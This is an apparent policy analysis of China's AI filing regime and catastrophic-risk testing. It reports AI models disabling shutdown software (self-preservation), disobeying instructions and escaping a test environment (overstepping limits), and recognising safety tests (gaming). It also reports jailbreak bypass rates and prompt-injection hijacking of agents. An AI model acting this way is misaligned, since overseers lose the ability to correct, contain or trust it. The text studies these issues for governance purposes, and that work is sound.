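The main practical question is whether a company can launch while officials are still dissatisfied. For a public chatbot or image generator built on the company's own model, the evidence favours Sheehan's view. ChinaTalk concluded that regulators get access to such products before launch and can keep them offline, and the Hangzhou company's experience fits that conclusion. The same applies to a company that offers the Chinese public an unfiled open-weight model hosted on its own servers, since Zhu and Lü advise that such a company will usually need a full filing.

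Angela Zhang's description fits other products better. An ordinary recommendation algorithm needs only the original algorithm filing, which the company may submit after launch. An app that calls a filed model goes through local registration, in which the company mainly identifies itself, the model, the service and its own safeguards. Her interviewees may have seen an early form of this lighter procedure, but their remarks are too brief to confirm it.

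The requirement can still be a licence even if, as she argues more broadly, it has not much hindered the large AI companies. Eleven companies received approval about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. A regulator that eventually approves nearly everyone still has the power to refuse, and could use it more strictly if it had a new reason to.

### Testing capacity and simpler procedures

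The CAC can block models, but its capacity to test them may be more limited. Its officials had trouble with technical details early on, and by 2024, one lawyer told ChinaTalk, the agency was also struggling to keep up with the number of filings. Several lawyers said that it had outsourced tests to other organisations, but ChinaTalk could not find out which ones. Outsourcing makes it easier to bring in specialists, for example in biology, but harder to judge how competent or independent the testers are.

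The same lawyer said the CAC considered sorting models by risk, so that only the riskier ones would go through the full procedure. It had relaxed its security assessments of data exports that spring, partly because of a similar backlog. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to simplify large-model filing, reduce companies' costs, and improve standards for classification, security testing and emergency response.

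Local governments now compete to make filing easier. Beijing had more than 200 filed models in January 2026, about 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). The next month, city officials announced that individual guidance for companies had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). If that average held nationwide, about 125 filings would be open at any time, based on the pace from May to October 2026. Officials can put batches of political questions to that many models, but they could hardly run a human uplift study on each. They would have to select the few models capable enough to need one.

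The present division between filing and registration doesn't pick out those models, because it depends on whether a product uses a model already on file, not directly on how dangerous the product could be. Zhu and Lü explain that a company can usually write its own prompts for a filed model, connect it to a database or arrange its work into a sequence of steps without changing its filing status. But such additions can turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on its own, and they may matter a great deal for cyberattacks.

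It is less clear when a retrained model needs a new filing. A company may need one if it changes a filed model so much that it controls what is in effect a separate model, but the public rules set no numerical threshold. Zhu and Lü suggest considering whether the weights have changed, whether the model's abilities have changed substantially, and who controls the model and is responsible for its output. This matters for catastrophic risk because even modest retraining can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

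In November 2026 the CAC simplified the paperwork again. According to its notice of 9 November, it replaced the old algorithm filing system with a single online system for filing generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services. This should make it easier for officials to connect a company's filings. The CAC announced no change to the tests.

### What filing already does, and how a model can avoid it

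Filing comes closest to the third of the six restraint tasks, the authority to stop. Officials can keep a public service offline until its developer changes the model, and large companies comply. This supports Kodama's view that the CAC could also enforce rules on catastrophic risk, although the CAC's power begins only when a company wants to launch a public service.

Filing also covers part of the monitoring task, through the continuing contact with providers, the inspection campaigns and the complaints platform. These are better suited to finding unlawful content or unfiled apps than to catching one user who is quietly planning an attack. Officials will find such users even harder to detect as models move onto phones, because a provider may never see what someone asks a model that runs entirely on the user's own device. The CAC listed seven services that run on the phone itself among the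 July and August 2026 filings, and three more in September and October.

Filing gives officials the access they would need to measure catastrophic risk, including time with the model before launch and some insight into its training data. But everyone ChinaTalk interviewed expected the tests to focus on content security. None of the steps that lawyers describe involves checking how well a developer protects its model weights from theft.

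Coverage is the largest gap, because a developer can avoid filing in four ways.

The Interim Measures exempt internal use, so a developer could run its most capable agents for months before officials test them. According to Legal 500, separate ethics-review rules have applied to AI research and development since March 2026, and they require outside experts to review highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at stake. Most projects, however, go only to a committee that the developer has set up.

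Selling to businesses is a less certain way to avoid filing. Officials have sometimes interpreted "public-facing" broadly, and if a business customer builds the model into a public app, someone must file or register that service. But if the customer uses the model only internally, it may never reach the testers. ChinaTalk thought the lighter burden might lead some companies to focus on business customers.

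A company can also launch a model abroad while it waits for approval in China. Foreign users can then misuse the model before any Chinese official has tested it. The CAC has little reason to object as long as its main concern is what people in China read, but a pathogen or cyberattack that starts abroad can reach China too.

Publishing a model's weights shifts the duty to file it to others. A Chinese company that uses the model to offer a service to the public in China must file it, but anyone who downloads it for private use or serves it only to users abroad does not have to.

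## What tests of Chinese models and company disclosures show

Chinese models decline many political requests that foreign models answer. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that the work behind those refusals has mostly not made the models more careful about weapons and cyberattacks. Models that avoid Chinese politics still help with dangerous tasks, especially when a user makes some effort to get round their safeguards. The content rules, which hardly mention catastrophic risk, therefore seem to do little to reduce it as a side effect.

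### Political refusals

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations per question. The questions concerned events that censors had removed from social media, cases from Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time and the American ones at most 2.8%. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, and about 22% of its responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

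The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or general caution can't explain all of it. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one from before the Interim Measures took effect. Both results fit the view that regulation caused the refusals. But ChatGLM's academic origins may also have made it more open, and Pan and Xu caution that their study does not establish a cause.

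Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, isolated the political element more cleanly by asking models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities and changing only the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, compared with 24.0% of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the request named Chinese cities.

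The Chinese models also refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of a government, compared with 23.6% of requests to express support for one. This resembles the public-opinion condition in the filing rules, which singles out social mobilisation.

Chinese regulation can't be the only cause, because the American models in the same experiment refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy. Training data may also contribute. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. A model could pick up some of the state's framing this way even if its developer never meant to censor anything.

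The language of a test also affects the result. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in late 2025 that when tested in Chinese, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models deflected, for example by giving heavily qualified advice, in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. A test that counts only outright refusals would miss these deflections.

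Developers enforce the restrictions in more than one place. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on DeepSeek's R1 that found the model's censorship persisted across languages and carried over to models that others had trained on R1's output. This suggests that the censorship is partly in the weights. Companies also add blocking to the chatbots they host. Ensafi and co-authors (2026), who conducted the first study of such blocking in Chinese services, argue that training alone is too unreliable to satisfy strictly enforced censorship rules.

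Together, these studies support Kodama's point about compliance, since Chinese developers appear to have changed both their models and their services to suit the authorities.

### Safeguards against dangerous requests

A political filter can be strict without screening out harmful content. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would write social media posts spreading harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state campaigns. The controls were requests for posts about 50 uncontroversial facts and 50 well-documented facts critical of China, such as the Chinese military's violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the requests about uncontroversial facts, 67% of those to spread the state campaigns' claims, and only 18% of those about facts critical of China.

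Other Chinese models behaved differently. Kimi K3's compliance fell from 88% on uncontroversial facts to 24% on facts critical of China, partly because a filter run by its developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 prompts. Compliance fell only from 99% to 92% for GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. The researchers tested only in English, and GLM-5.2 might be stricter in Chinese.

CAISI's tests allow a more direct comparison between censorship and safety. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, and by December 2025 it was also the most censored Chinese model CAISI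 had tested. Its developer had clearly trained it to avoid certain subjects, but this training gave little protection against malicious users.

Newer Chinese models refuse direct requests more reliably. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 cyberattack requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even under a public jailbreak. But it refused none of ten practical tasks in developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The model seems to have reacted to the stated purpose more than to the work itself. In biology, it answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The biology test measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct or useful.

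*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports the most recent results, which show an even larger gap between direct requests and deliberate attacks. Moonshot's newest model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when testers attacked its safeguards. The 2025 standard's refusal test requires a model to refuse 95% of the questions. If officials added questions about weapons to that test, this model would pass easily.

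Even political refusals can often be bypassed. In preliminary results from Liu and colleagues, an automated attack obtained answers to 74.5% of the political requests that Chinese models had first refused in English. Across the ten models tested, how often a model refused had essentially no relation to how well its refusals withstood attack.

This weakness may not matter much for censorship. Liu and colleagues draw on the political scientist Margaret Roberts, who argues that censorship can work by making information inconvenient to get, which deters most people even though a determined few succeed. Catastrophic misuse would come from those determined few, so a safeguard that turns away 99% of curious users may achieve what the CAC wants but do almost nothing to stop a terrorist.

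### Cyber capability and the test of Kimi K3

A model may also fail to cause harm because it lacks the skill. In July 2026, the British AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

In the first test, ExploitBench, a model has to build the most powerful exploit it can for each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the most capable models achieved it for 20 on average.

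The second test simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways, since nobody was defending the network and its designers had made sure that a full attack was possible.

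Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. In the same month, Quelle and colleagues found that Moonshot's filter blocked true statements about Chinese politics. The comparison is inexact because the two teams may have accessed the model through different set-ups, but it suggests that Moonshot had put much more effort into blocking political content than cyberattacks.

Kimi K3 had weaker results than the American models, but this doesn't show that Chinese regulation held it back. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's output, may explain the gap. A model trained this way might copy the stronger model's answers to common tasks without acquiring all of its skill at rarer ones.

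The gap is also unlikely to offer lasting protection. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* puts DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in overall capability in spring 2026. By July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only four months before GLM-5.2. These are different measures, so they don't prove that China is catching up. However, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the British institute also found a shrinking gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity. The institute had tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and on long attacks in simulated networks.

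### Tests for loss of control

Public tests of how Chinese models behave as agents are rarer. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 versions in several of them, including scenarios that involved blackmail or dangerous tools. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of the tests, compared with 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a separate long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere.

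The drop from 39% to 2% shows that the model could follow a clear instruction about shutdown, but also that safety depended on someone remembering to give it. In the other task, the testers gave a clear instruction and the model disobeyed it.

Kimi K3's escape from a British government test environment in August 2026 is less useful evidence about Chinese regulation. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) attributes the account to Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity firm, which saw the escape as a sign of insufficient cyber controls. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been involved in similar breaches. The incident shows that content control did not prevent the escape, but it does not show that content control made the escape more likely.

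Tests of this kind are also becoming harder to interpret, because models increasingly recognise them. Fangcun's researchers noticed this in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models do. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* concludes that regulators may have to improve the tests before they can build effective enforcement on them. Officials who test models before launch would face this problem too. If a chatbot behaves differently during tests, censors can still read its public answers later, but a dangerous agent's first failure outside the test may already cause serious damage.

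### Testers, versions and commercial motives

Much of the public evidence comes from CAISI, an American agency with a political mandate. When it released its DeepSeek evaluation, the US commerce secretary used the results to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. This is a reason to be careful with CAISI's choice of tests and comparisons. But the British institute shared responsibility for the Kimi K3 results, and Fangcun, which took no money, computing power or special access from DeepSeek, also found serious gaps.

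Testers also choose which models to examine and when to publish. According to an article on the legal site Just Security, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stalled inside the government. The article's author led AI diplomacy at the US State Department and favours restrictions on Chinese AI. Until 2026 the British institute had published only on American systems, and Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model it assessed separately. The public record is therefore too patchy to show a reliable trend in the safety of Chinese models.

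The results also depend on which version of a model is tested. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers without extra filters, but its safeguard tests used the public versions of the American models, with the developers' filters on. This is a fair comparison for someone who wants to misuse a model and can download GLM-5.2. It is less fair to Z.ai's own chatbot, which may have filters that CAISI didn't test, so the results can't show how safe the filed service in China is.

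Companies also have commercial reasons to improve safety. In 2025, agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to obey instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from their task. In 2026, no publicly available hijacking attack of this kind succeeded against GLM-5.2. Hijacking is not among the 31 content risks, but business customers want agents that don't leak their passwords. Z.ai may well have strengthened GLM-5.2's defenses for them and not for the CAC. Commercial motives can also work against safety, because skill at finding and exploiting software flaws overlaps with the coding ability that companies compete to sell.

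### Chinese evaluations and the ministry's benchmark

Some Chinese institutions already test for catastrophic risk. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, evaluated about 20 Chinese and Western models. According to Import AI, its researchers found that models had become capable enough to pose some non-trivial risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also saw early signs of self-replication and deception. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were generally more capable but less safe.

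The laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI also wrote a framework for managing such risks, which appeared in July 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, a model that approaches a "yellow line" should get more safeguards and oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" may face limits on further development or release. One red line in biology is making harmful agents easier to acquire and spread, and the framework names benchmarks that developers can use to test for this. The framework comes close to providing what the content standard lacks, but it is voluntary.

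Among these testers, CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, has the closest links to government. In 2025 it tested 15 code-writing models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Z.ai's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. According to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeff Ding, CAICT anonymised most of its results. This makes it hard for the public to tell which models to avoid, though the developers can still learn from the test.

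For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The programme included the safety of coding models, tools for automating security work with agents, and the degree of autonomy in AI coding. These subjects are more relevant to cyberattacks and loss of control than the 31 content risks are. But registration is voluntary, so a developer can keep a worrying model out of the tests.

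In July 2026 another body under the industry ministry, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began to build a benchmark for large models. It said that existing frameworks did not meet the complex needs of safety governance. As Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports, the benchmark will measure six things:

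- content safety
- value alignment
- robustness
- fairness
- privacy protection
- trustworthiness

The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the 2025 content standard, so the centre has probably adopted that list. It will combine automated stress tests with human oversight, and its aims include reducing jailbreaks, data leaks and false statements. Work on jailbreaks would help against any kind of misuse. But none of the six dimensions obviously measures whether a model can design a pathogen, carry out a cyberattack or resist shutdown. Unless the centre adds such tests, the ministry will mostly measure the same things as the CAC, even though it is better placed to judge technical dangers.

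### What companies promise and publish

Zhang and colleagues quote pledges by the seventeen companies that signed the December 2024 safety commitments to keep testing models throughout their life. This testing includes checks on alignment and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The companies also promised a system for dealing with vulnerabilities. An updated version in July 2025 called for closer assessment of the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five new companies joined. Zhang and colleagues think the new wording may refer to catastrophic misuse, but it is too vague to tell. The commitments they quote contain no threshold at which a company would have to stop.

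Outsiders can rarely check whether companies keep these promises. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities, but it did not publish the results. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2's coding scores when it released the model, but CAISI found no results from the company on cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. The law puts little pressure on companies to do more. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, Professor Zhang Linghan, head of an AI governance institute at a Chinese university, says that Chinese rules on frontier AI don't require regular red teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

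Moonshot disclosed more than most companies when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It said it had removed data related to cyberattacks from the model's training and practice tasks while keeping general coding skills. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability.

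This resembles a frontier safety policy because it links release to a dangerous capability, but the limit depends on what other developers have already built. Each time a rival produces a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot can release a better one too, even if both are dangerous. A fixed threshold, such as the ability to break into a defended company network unaided, would not change as rivals' models improved.

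Moonshot made its announcement about a week after the government proposed export controls on AI tools for producing malware. The company may have been responding to that proposal, public concern about hacking, or its own tests. Whatever the reason, a leading Chinese developer accepted some loss of capability for the sake of safety, though no rule required it to.

### Which content techniques could work against weapons

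Companies control political content with three main techniques, and each could be of some use against weapons misuse.

| Technique | Use against weapons misuse | Effect on downloaded weights | Use against loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Keeps out specialised dangerous knowledge | Lasts unless someone teaches the model the missing material | Little |
| Training the model to refuse | Deters casual requests | Users can remove the refusals | Little |
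| Filtering inputs and outputs | Catches some requests that get past the refusals | None, unless the new operator installs the filter | Some, if the filter also checks an agent's actions |

Data filtering is probably the most promising of the three, because a model can't output what it never learned. Moonshot's filtered model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 81.0% on the company's internal cyber benchmark, while a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%. But the filtered model was still good at hacking and outperformed its predecessor.

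Cyberattack skills may be especially hard to filter out, because a model that can repair software already has many of the skills an attacker needs. Moonshot deliberately kept those general skills. Knowledge of how to make a virus more transmissible comes from a narrower literature, which a developer could perhaps remove with less damage to the model's other abilities. Chinese companies already have the staff and software to search huge collections of text for banned material, but they would need biologists to tell them what to look for.

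Trained refusals take fewer resources, and Chinese developers have a lot of experience with them. They can stop a user who asks a dangerous question out of curiosity or on impulse. But the results for Kimi K3.1 Pro show that they may do little to stop someone who prepares an attack. GLM-5.2's behaviour also suggests that a model may refuse a request that sounds criminal, then do the same work when it looks like an ordinary technical task.

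Filters on a company's own servers add a second check that doesn't depend on the model's training. Moonshot's political filter shows that a Chinese company can block a whole subject before the model answers. A keyword list would work poorly for biology, since a dangerous question may contain only words that students use every day. Specialists would have to train a classifier to distinguish dangerous questions from ordinary ones, and the company would have to accept sometimes turning away honest researchers.

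Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer's server filters no longer apply to copies that others run, and users can remove the model's trained refusals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that even well-meaning users may accidentally weaken an open model's safeguards while adapting it to another purpose, and that standard tests often fail to detect the damage. Political censorship can be weakened in the same ways, but the CAC can largely tolerate this because filing gives officials a second chance to check a modified model before it reaches the Chinese public. They get no such chance when someone runs the model privately to plan an attack.

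Content techniques do even less about loss of control, because the danger comes from an agent's actions rather than its words. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stopped another agent's program to free up memory, it probably used a command that system administrators type every day. Neither a list of banned words nor a filter on training data would have caught it. Developers can train agents to accept shutdown and respect limits, much as they train chatbots to refuse, but this training requires realistic long tasks, which the content standard's question banks don't contain.

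Content regulators come closest to addressing this problem when they examine a model's written reasoning. According to ChinAI, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning processes they examined in DeepSeek R1 touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content security risk. The same kind of check could alert an operator to an agent that is planning to evade a shutdown. But if companies respond by training their models to keep sensitive material out of the reasoning, the agents may be no safer, and operators would lose one of their few warnings.

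## Proposals for adding catastrophic risk to the filing system

The content rules do little about weapons or loss of control, so officials would have to add those dangers to the filing system. Under the most detailed published proposal, by Zhang and colleagues, the CAC would approve a model only if its developer had adopted a frontier safety policy and the model had passed dangerous capability evaluations.

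Their argument has four steps:

1. China's leaders have asked for early warning of AI risks and for a system of emergency response.
2. Chinese law already divides emergency work into four phases, which begin well before anything goes wrong.
3. Frontier safety policies do much of what the first two phases require.
4. Regulators already make AI companies meet detailed numerical requirements on content, so they could enforce requirements on catastrophic risk too.

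The Politburo made the request for early warning in April 2025. A month later, in a white paper on national security, the State Council called for "agile governance, tiered management, and rapid, effective response" in technologies such as AI. Some Chinese experts had already gone further in September 2024, when Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan, who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, signed an international statement urging governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness.

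The American analyst Holden Karnofsky calls the promises in a frontier safety policy if-then commitments. Officials who think the danger is remote can still agree to one, because it requires little beyond testing until a model reaches the threshold. This is an advantage in a government that also wants its AI companies to move fast.

### The four-phase emergency system

China's Emergency Response Law, which the legislature revised in 2024, sets out the four phases. Officials have used them for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. Zhang and colleagues suggest AI measures for each:

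| Phase | Existing emergency system | Proposed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Emergency plans, hazard checks, drills | Danger thresholds with matching safeguards; shared benchmarks; a direct channel to the authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Monitoring networks; four colour-coded warning levels | Regular dangerous capability evaluations; checks for suspicious requests; searches for AI systems that copy themselves |
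| Response and rescue | Rescue work; power to halt activities that could worsen the damage | Suspension of public and internal access; incident reports |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigation and rebuilding | Reviews that look for causes without assigning blame; updated policies; exercises |

The proposal focuses on the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare it to fire-resistant building codes that prevent fires, rather than fire escapes that limit the losses.

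The law also imposes duties that could apply to AI before China has an AI law. Article 35 requires every organisation to regularly check for hazards in its own work, take precautions and report possible emergencies to the authorities. Unlike the Interim Measures, it has no exemption for companies that use a model only internally.

However, the article gives no guidance on what counts as a hazard in an AI model. Article 36 is more specific. It requires emergency plans and equipment from mines, smelters, builders and companies that handle explosives, dangerous chemicals or radioactive material, but it doesn't mention AI developers. Under Article 96, officials can suspend a company's business, revoke its licences and fine it up to RMB 1 million, but only after its failures have led to a serious emergency or made one worse.

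The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed in full, names AI security in a long list of things that officials should monitor, along with traffic, plant pests and unusual movements in finance. AI security is not among the types of emergency that the plan defines. The closest types are cybersecurity, network data and information security incidents, which the plan classes as accidents, like mining disasters and oil spills. Zhang and colleagues write that the plan places AI security incidents next to earthquakes and infectious diseases, and they conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks, but the text only partly supports them.

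The plan asks officials to watch AI but doesn't define an AI emergency, so it is unclear who would take charge of one. The party office that runs the CAC coordinates the response to cyber, data and information security incidents, while the National Health Commission handles health emergencies. If someone used a chatbot to make a pathogen, the health authorities would probably lead. They would need the CAC's records on the model and would have to get them under the plan's general information-sharing provisions.

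Two other parts of the plan suit catastrophic AI risk well. One requires officials to raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous. The other lets them suspend business and production once they have issued a warning, before any accident happens. To use this power against an AI developer, they would first have to decide which test results justify a warning.

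### Emergency guidelines for generative AI

In September 2025, TC260 adopted non-binding guidelines that adapt the four phases to generative AI. Companies should set up and train a response team, hold drills and create automatic alerts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. They should also maintain keyword libraries, a familiar content-control tool.

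The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, which TC260 took from a general standard on information security. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) gives content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks as examples. Zhang and colleagues add model tampering and backdoors (hidden ways to make a model misbehave). The guidelines assign each incident one of four severity levels, based on the importance of the affected service and data, the business losses and the harm to society. Companies should report incidents of Level 3 or above immediately and include less severe ones in routine reports.

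These criteria work reasonably well for a data leak, because the damage has already begun. They are less suitable for a dangerous capability that a developer discovers before anyone has misused it. If a company finds that its model can help a novice make a toxin, no service has failed and nobody has lost money, so the discovery might be rated low or not count as an incident. To give early warning of catastrophic risk, the guidelines would have to require companies to report such a test result even when it has caused no harm.

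### What each restraint task would need

Some of the six restraint tasks need only a new technical standard, while others need new legal powers or institutions.

| Task | Existing parts to keep | New standard | New law or institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the right models | Filing of public services | Extra tests for models above a set capability or amount of computing power | Duties for internal use, research and services sold only abroad |
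| Measure dangerous capabilities | Access before launch; records; numerical pass marks | Biological, cyber and autonomy tests, each with its own threshold | Specialist testers with secure facilities |
| Stop training, use or release | Power to withhold approval or suspend a service | Test results that oblige officials to act | Power over training, internal use and publication of weights |
| Protect weights | General network security; separate environments for training and running a model | Stronger security for more capable models | A rule on open release |
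| Monitor and respond | Input monitoring; incident reports; drills | Reports of dangerous test results and near misses | Duties for cloud companies; a central response team |
| Supply experts and priority | Expert groups under the emergency plan | Qualifications for testers | Permanent staff, a budget and a clear lead agency |

The new standards would be the easiest part, since TC260 could write them and the CAC could ask for the assessment results at filing. Hogue-Spears argues in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that extending the assessment to dangerous capabilities needs "no new legal theory, only new standards". The additions would include disclosure of advanced cyber and autonomous capabilities, conditions on who may use the model, and stricter checks after a company retrains it or connects it to new tools.

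A technical standard could plausibly add tests for catastrophic risk, because Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment without specifying what it must contain. But a standard could not bring research and internal tools under the rules, because Hogue-Spears accepts that they are exempt and a standard cannot override an exemption in the rules it supports. It also cannot settle whether the rules cover open release, which is unclear.

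China could use its planned AI legislation to close these gaps. Zhang and colleagues point to a model law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which would require providers to assess risks before and during deployment and to set up a system in advance to manage them. Legislators would still have to extend these duties to developers that never deploy a model publicly.

Monitoring has the most existing parts to build on. Binding CAC rules that took effect in November 2025 require companies to report some network security incidents within four hours. The rules cover events that harm networks, information systems or the data and applications in them (DLA Piper, 2025). The theft of a model's weights would probably qualify, but a worrying test result would not.

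China is developing rules for AI agents separately. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that identify "operational loss of control" as a risk. The guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, The Straits Times reports. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper introducing a safety benchmark for agents, describes a planned Chinese standard that should cover human intervention in high-risk operations and emergency shutdown. These measures address loss of control more directly than anything in the content standard.

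Zhang and colleagues also want cloud companies to monitor their computing clusters for AI systems that copy themselves. This could catch models that never went through filing. But it would require new duties for companies that the filing system mostly doesn't cover, and technical work on distinguishing rogue copies from ordinary customers' programs.

### One model under two filing systems

To see what the amendment would change, suppose a Chinese company finishes training a large model in March. Its engineers have used early versions as coding agents since January. It plans to launch a chatbot in June and publish the weights on the same day.

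Under the current system, the company tests the model on content. Of 1,000 sampled answers, 960 are acceptable, and the model refuses 97% of the questions it should refuse. Officials question the model through test accounts and dislike some of its answers about party history, so the company retrains it, and it passes in June. The company then puts the chatbot and the weights online, though nobody has had to check whether the model can help someone grow a virus or break into a network.

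Under the amended system, the company also submits a frontier safety policy with three thresholds:

- **Biology:** With the model's help, the share of novices who complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task is at least 20 percentage points higher than with a search engine alone.
- **Cyber:** The model breaks into a defended test network at least once in ten attempts.
- **Autonomy:** The model disables a shutdown mechanism after testers have told it to leave the mechanism alone.

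In the biology study, 10% of the novices succeed with a search engine and 30% with the model, so the model reaches the threshold. A small study could not have shown this reliably. With 20 people in each group, two would succeed with the search engine and six with the model, and chance alone produces a gap at least that large in roughly a quarter of such studies. Testers would need about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

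The model fails all ten cyberattacks, which is encouraging, but its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The model also does not tamper with the shutdown mechanism.

The biology result triggers the safeguards in the company's policy. The company must either remove the dangerous knowledge and test again, or keep the model on its own servers behind filters that specialists have tried and failed to defeat. Officials withhold approval until it does one or the other. Under a full duty to stop, the company would also have to keep the weights private, restrict its engineers' access and postpone training a stronger version.

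The CAC could enforce only the first part of this under the present rules. If the CAC refused the filing, the company could still keep using the model internally and upload the weights. A duty to stop would therefore need a legal basis beyond the rules on filing public services.

Zhang and colleagues also propose that each policy should identify, at a minimum, several capability thresholds that the current model has not reached and the safeguards for each. A company would then have to plan its defences against a capable hacking agent, for example, before building one. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether developers or the government should set the thresholds.

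### Objections to the proposal

The CAC's content examiners are not biologists or hackers, and a poor test could be worse than none if it gave a dangerous model official approval. But the examiners would not have to run the tests themselves. The CAC has reportedly outsourced some of its current testing, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could run the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations on every new frontier model and report the results.

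This answers the objection better for running tests than for interpreting them. WMDP-Bio, a biology benchmark that the laboratory's framework recommends, consists of multiple-choice questions, and a high score doesn't prove that a model would help anyone carry out experiments. Officials would still need their own specialists to decide which results are too dangerous, especially when a company's experts disagree.

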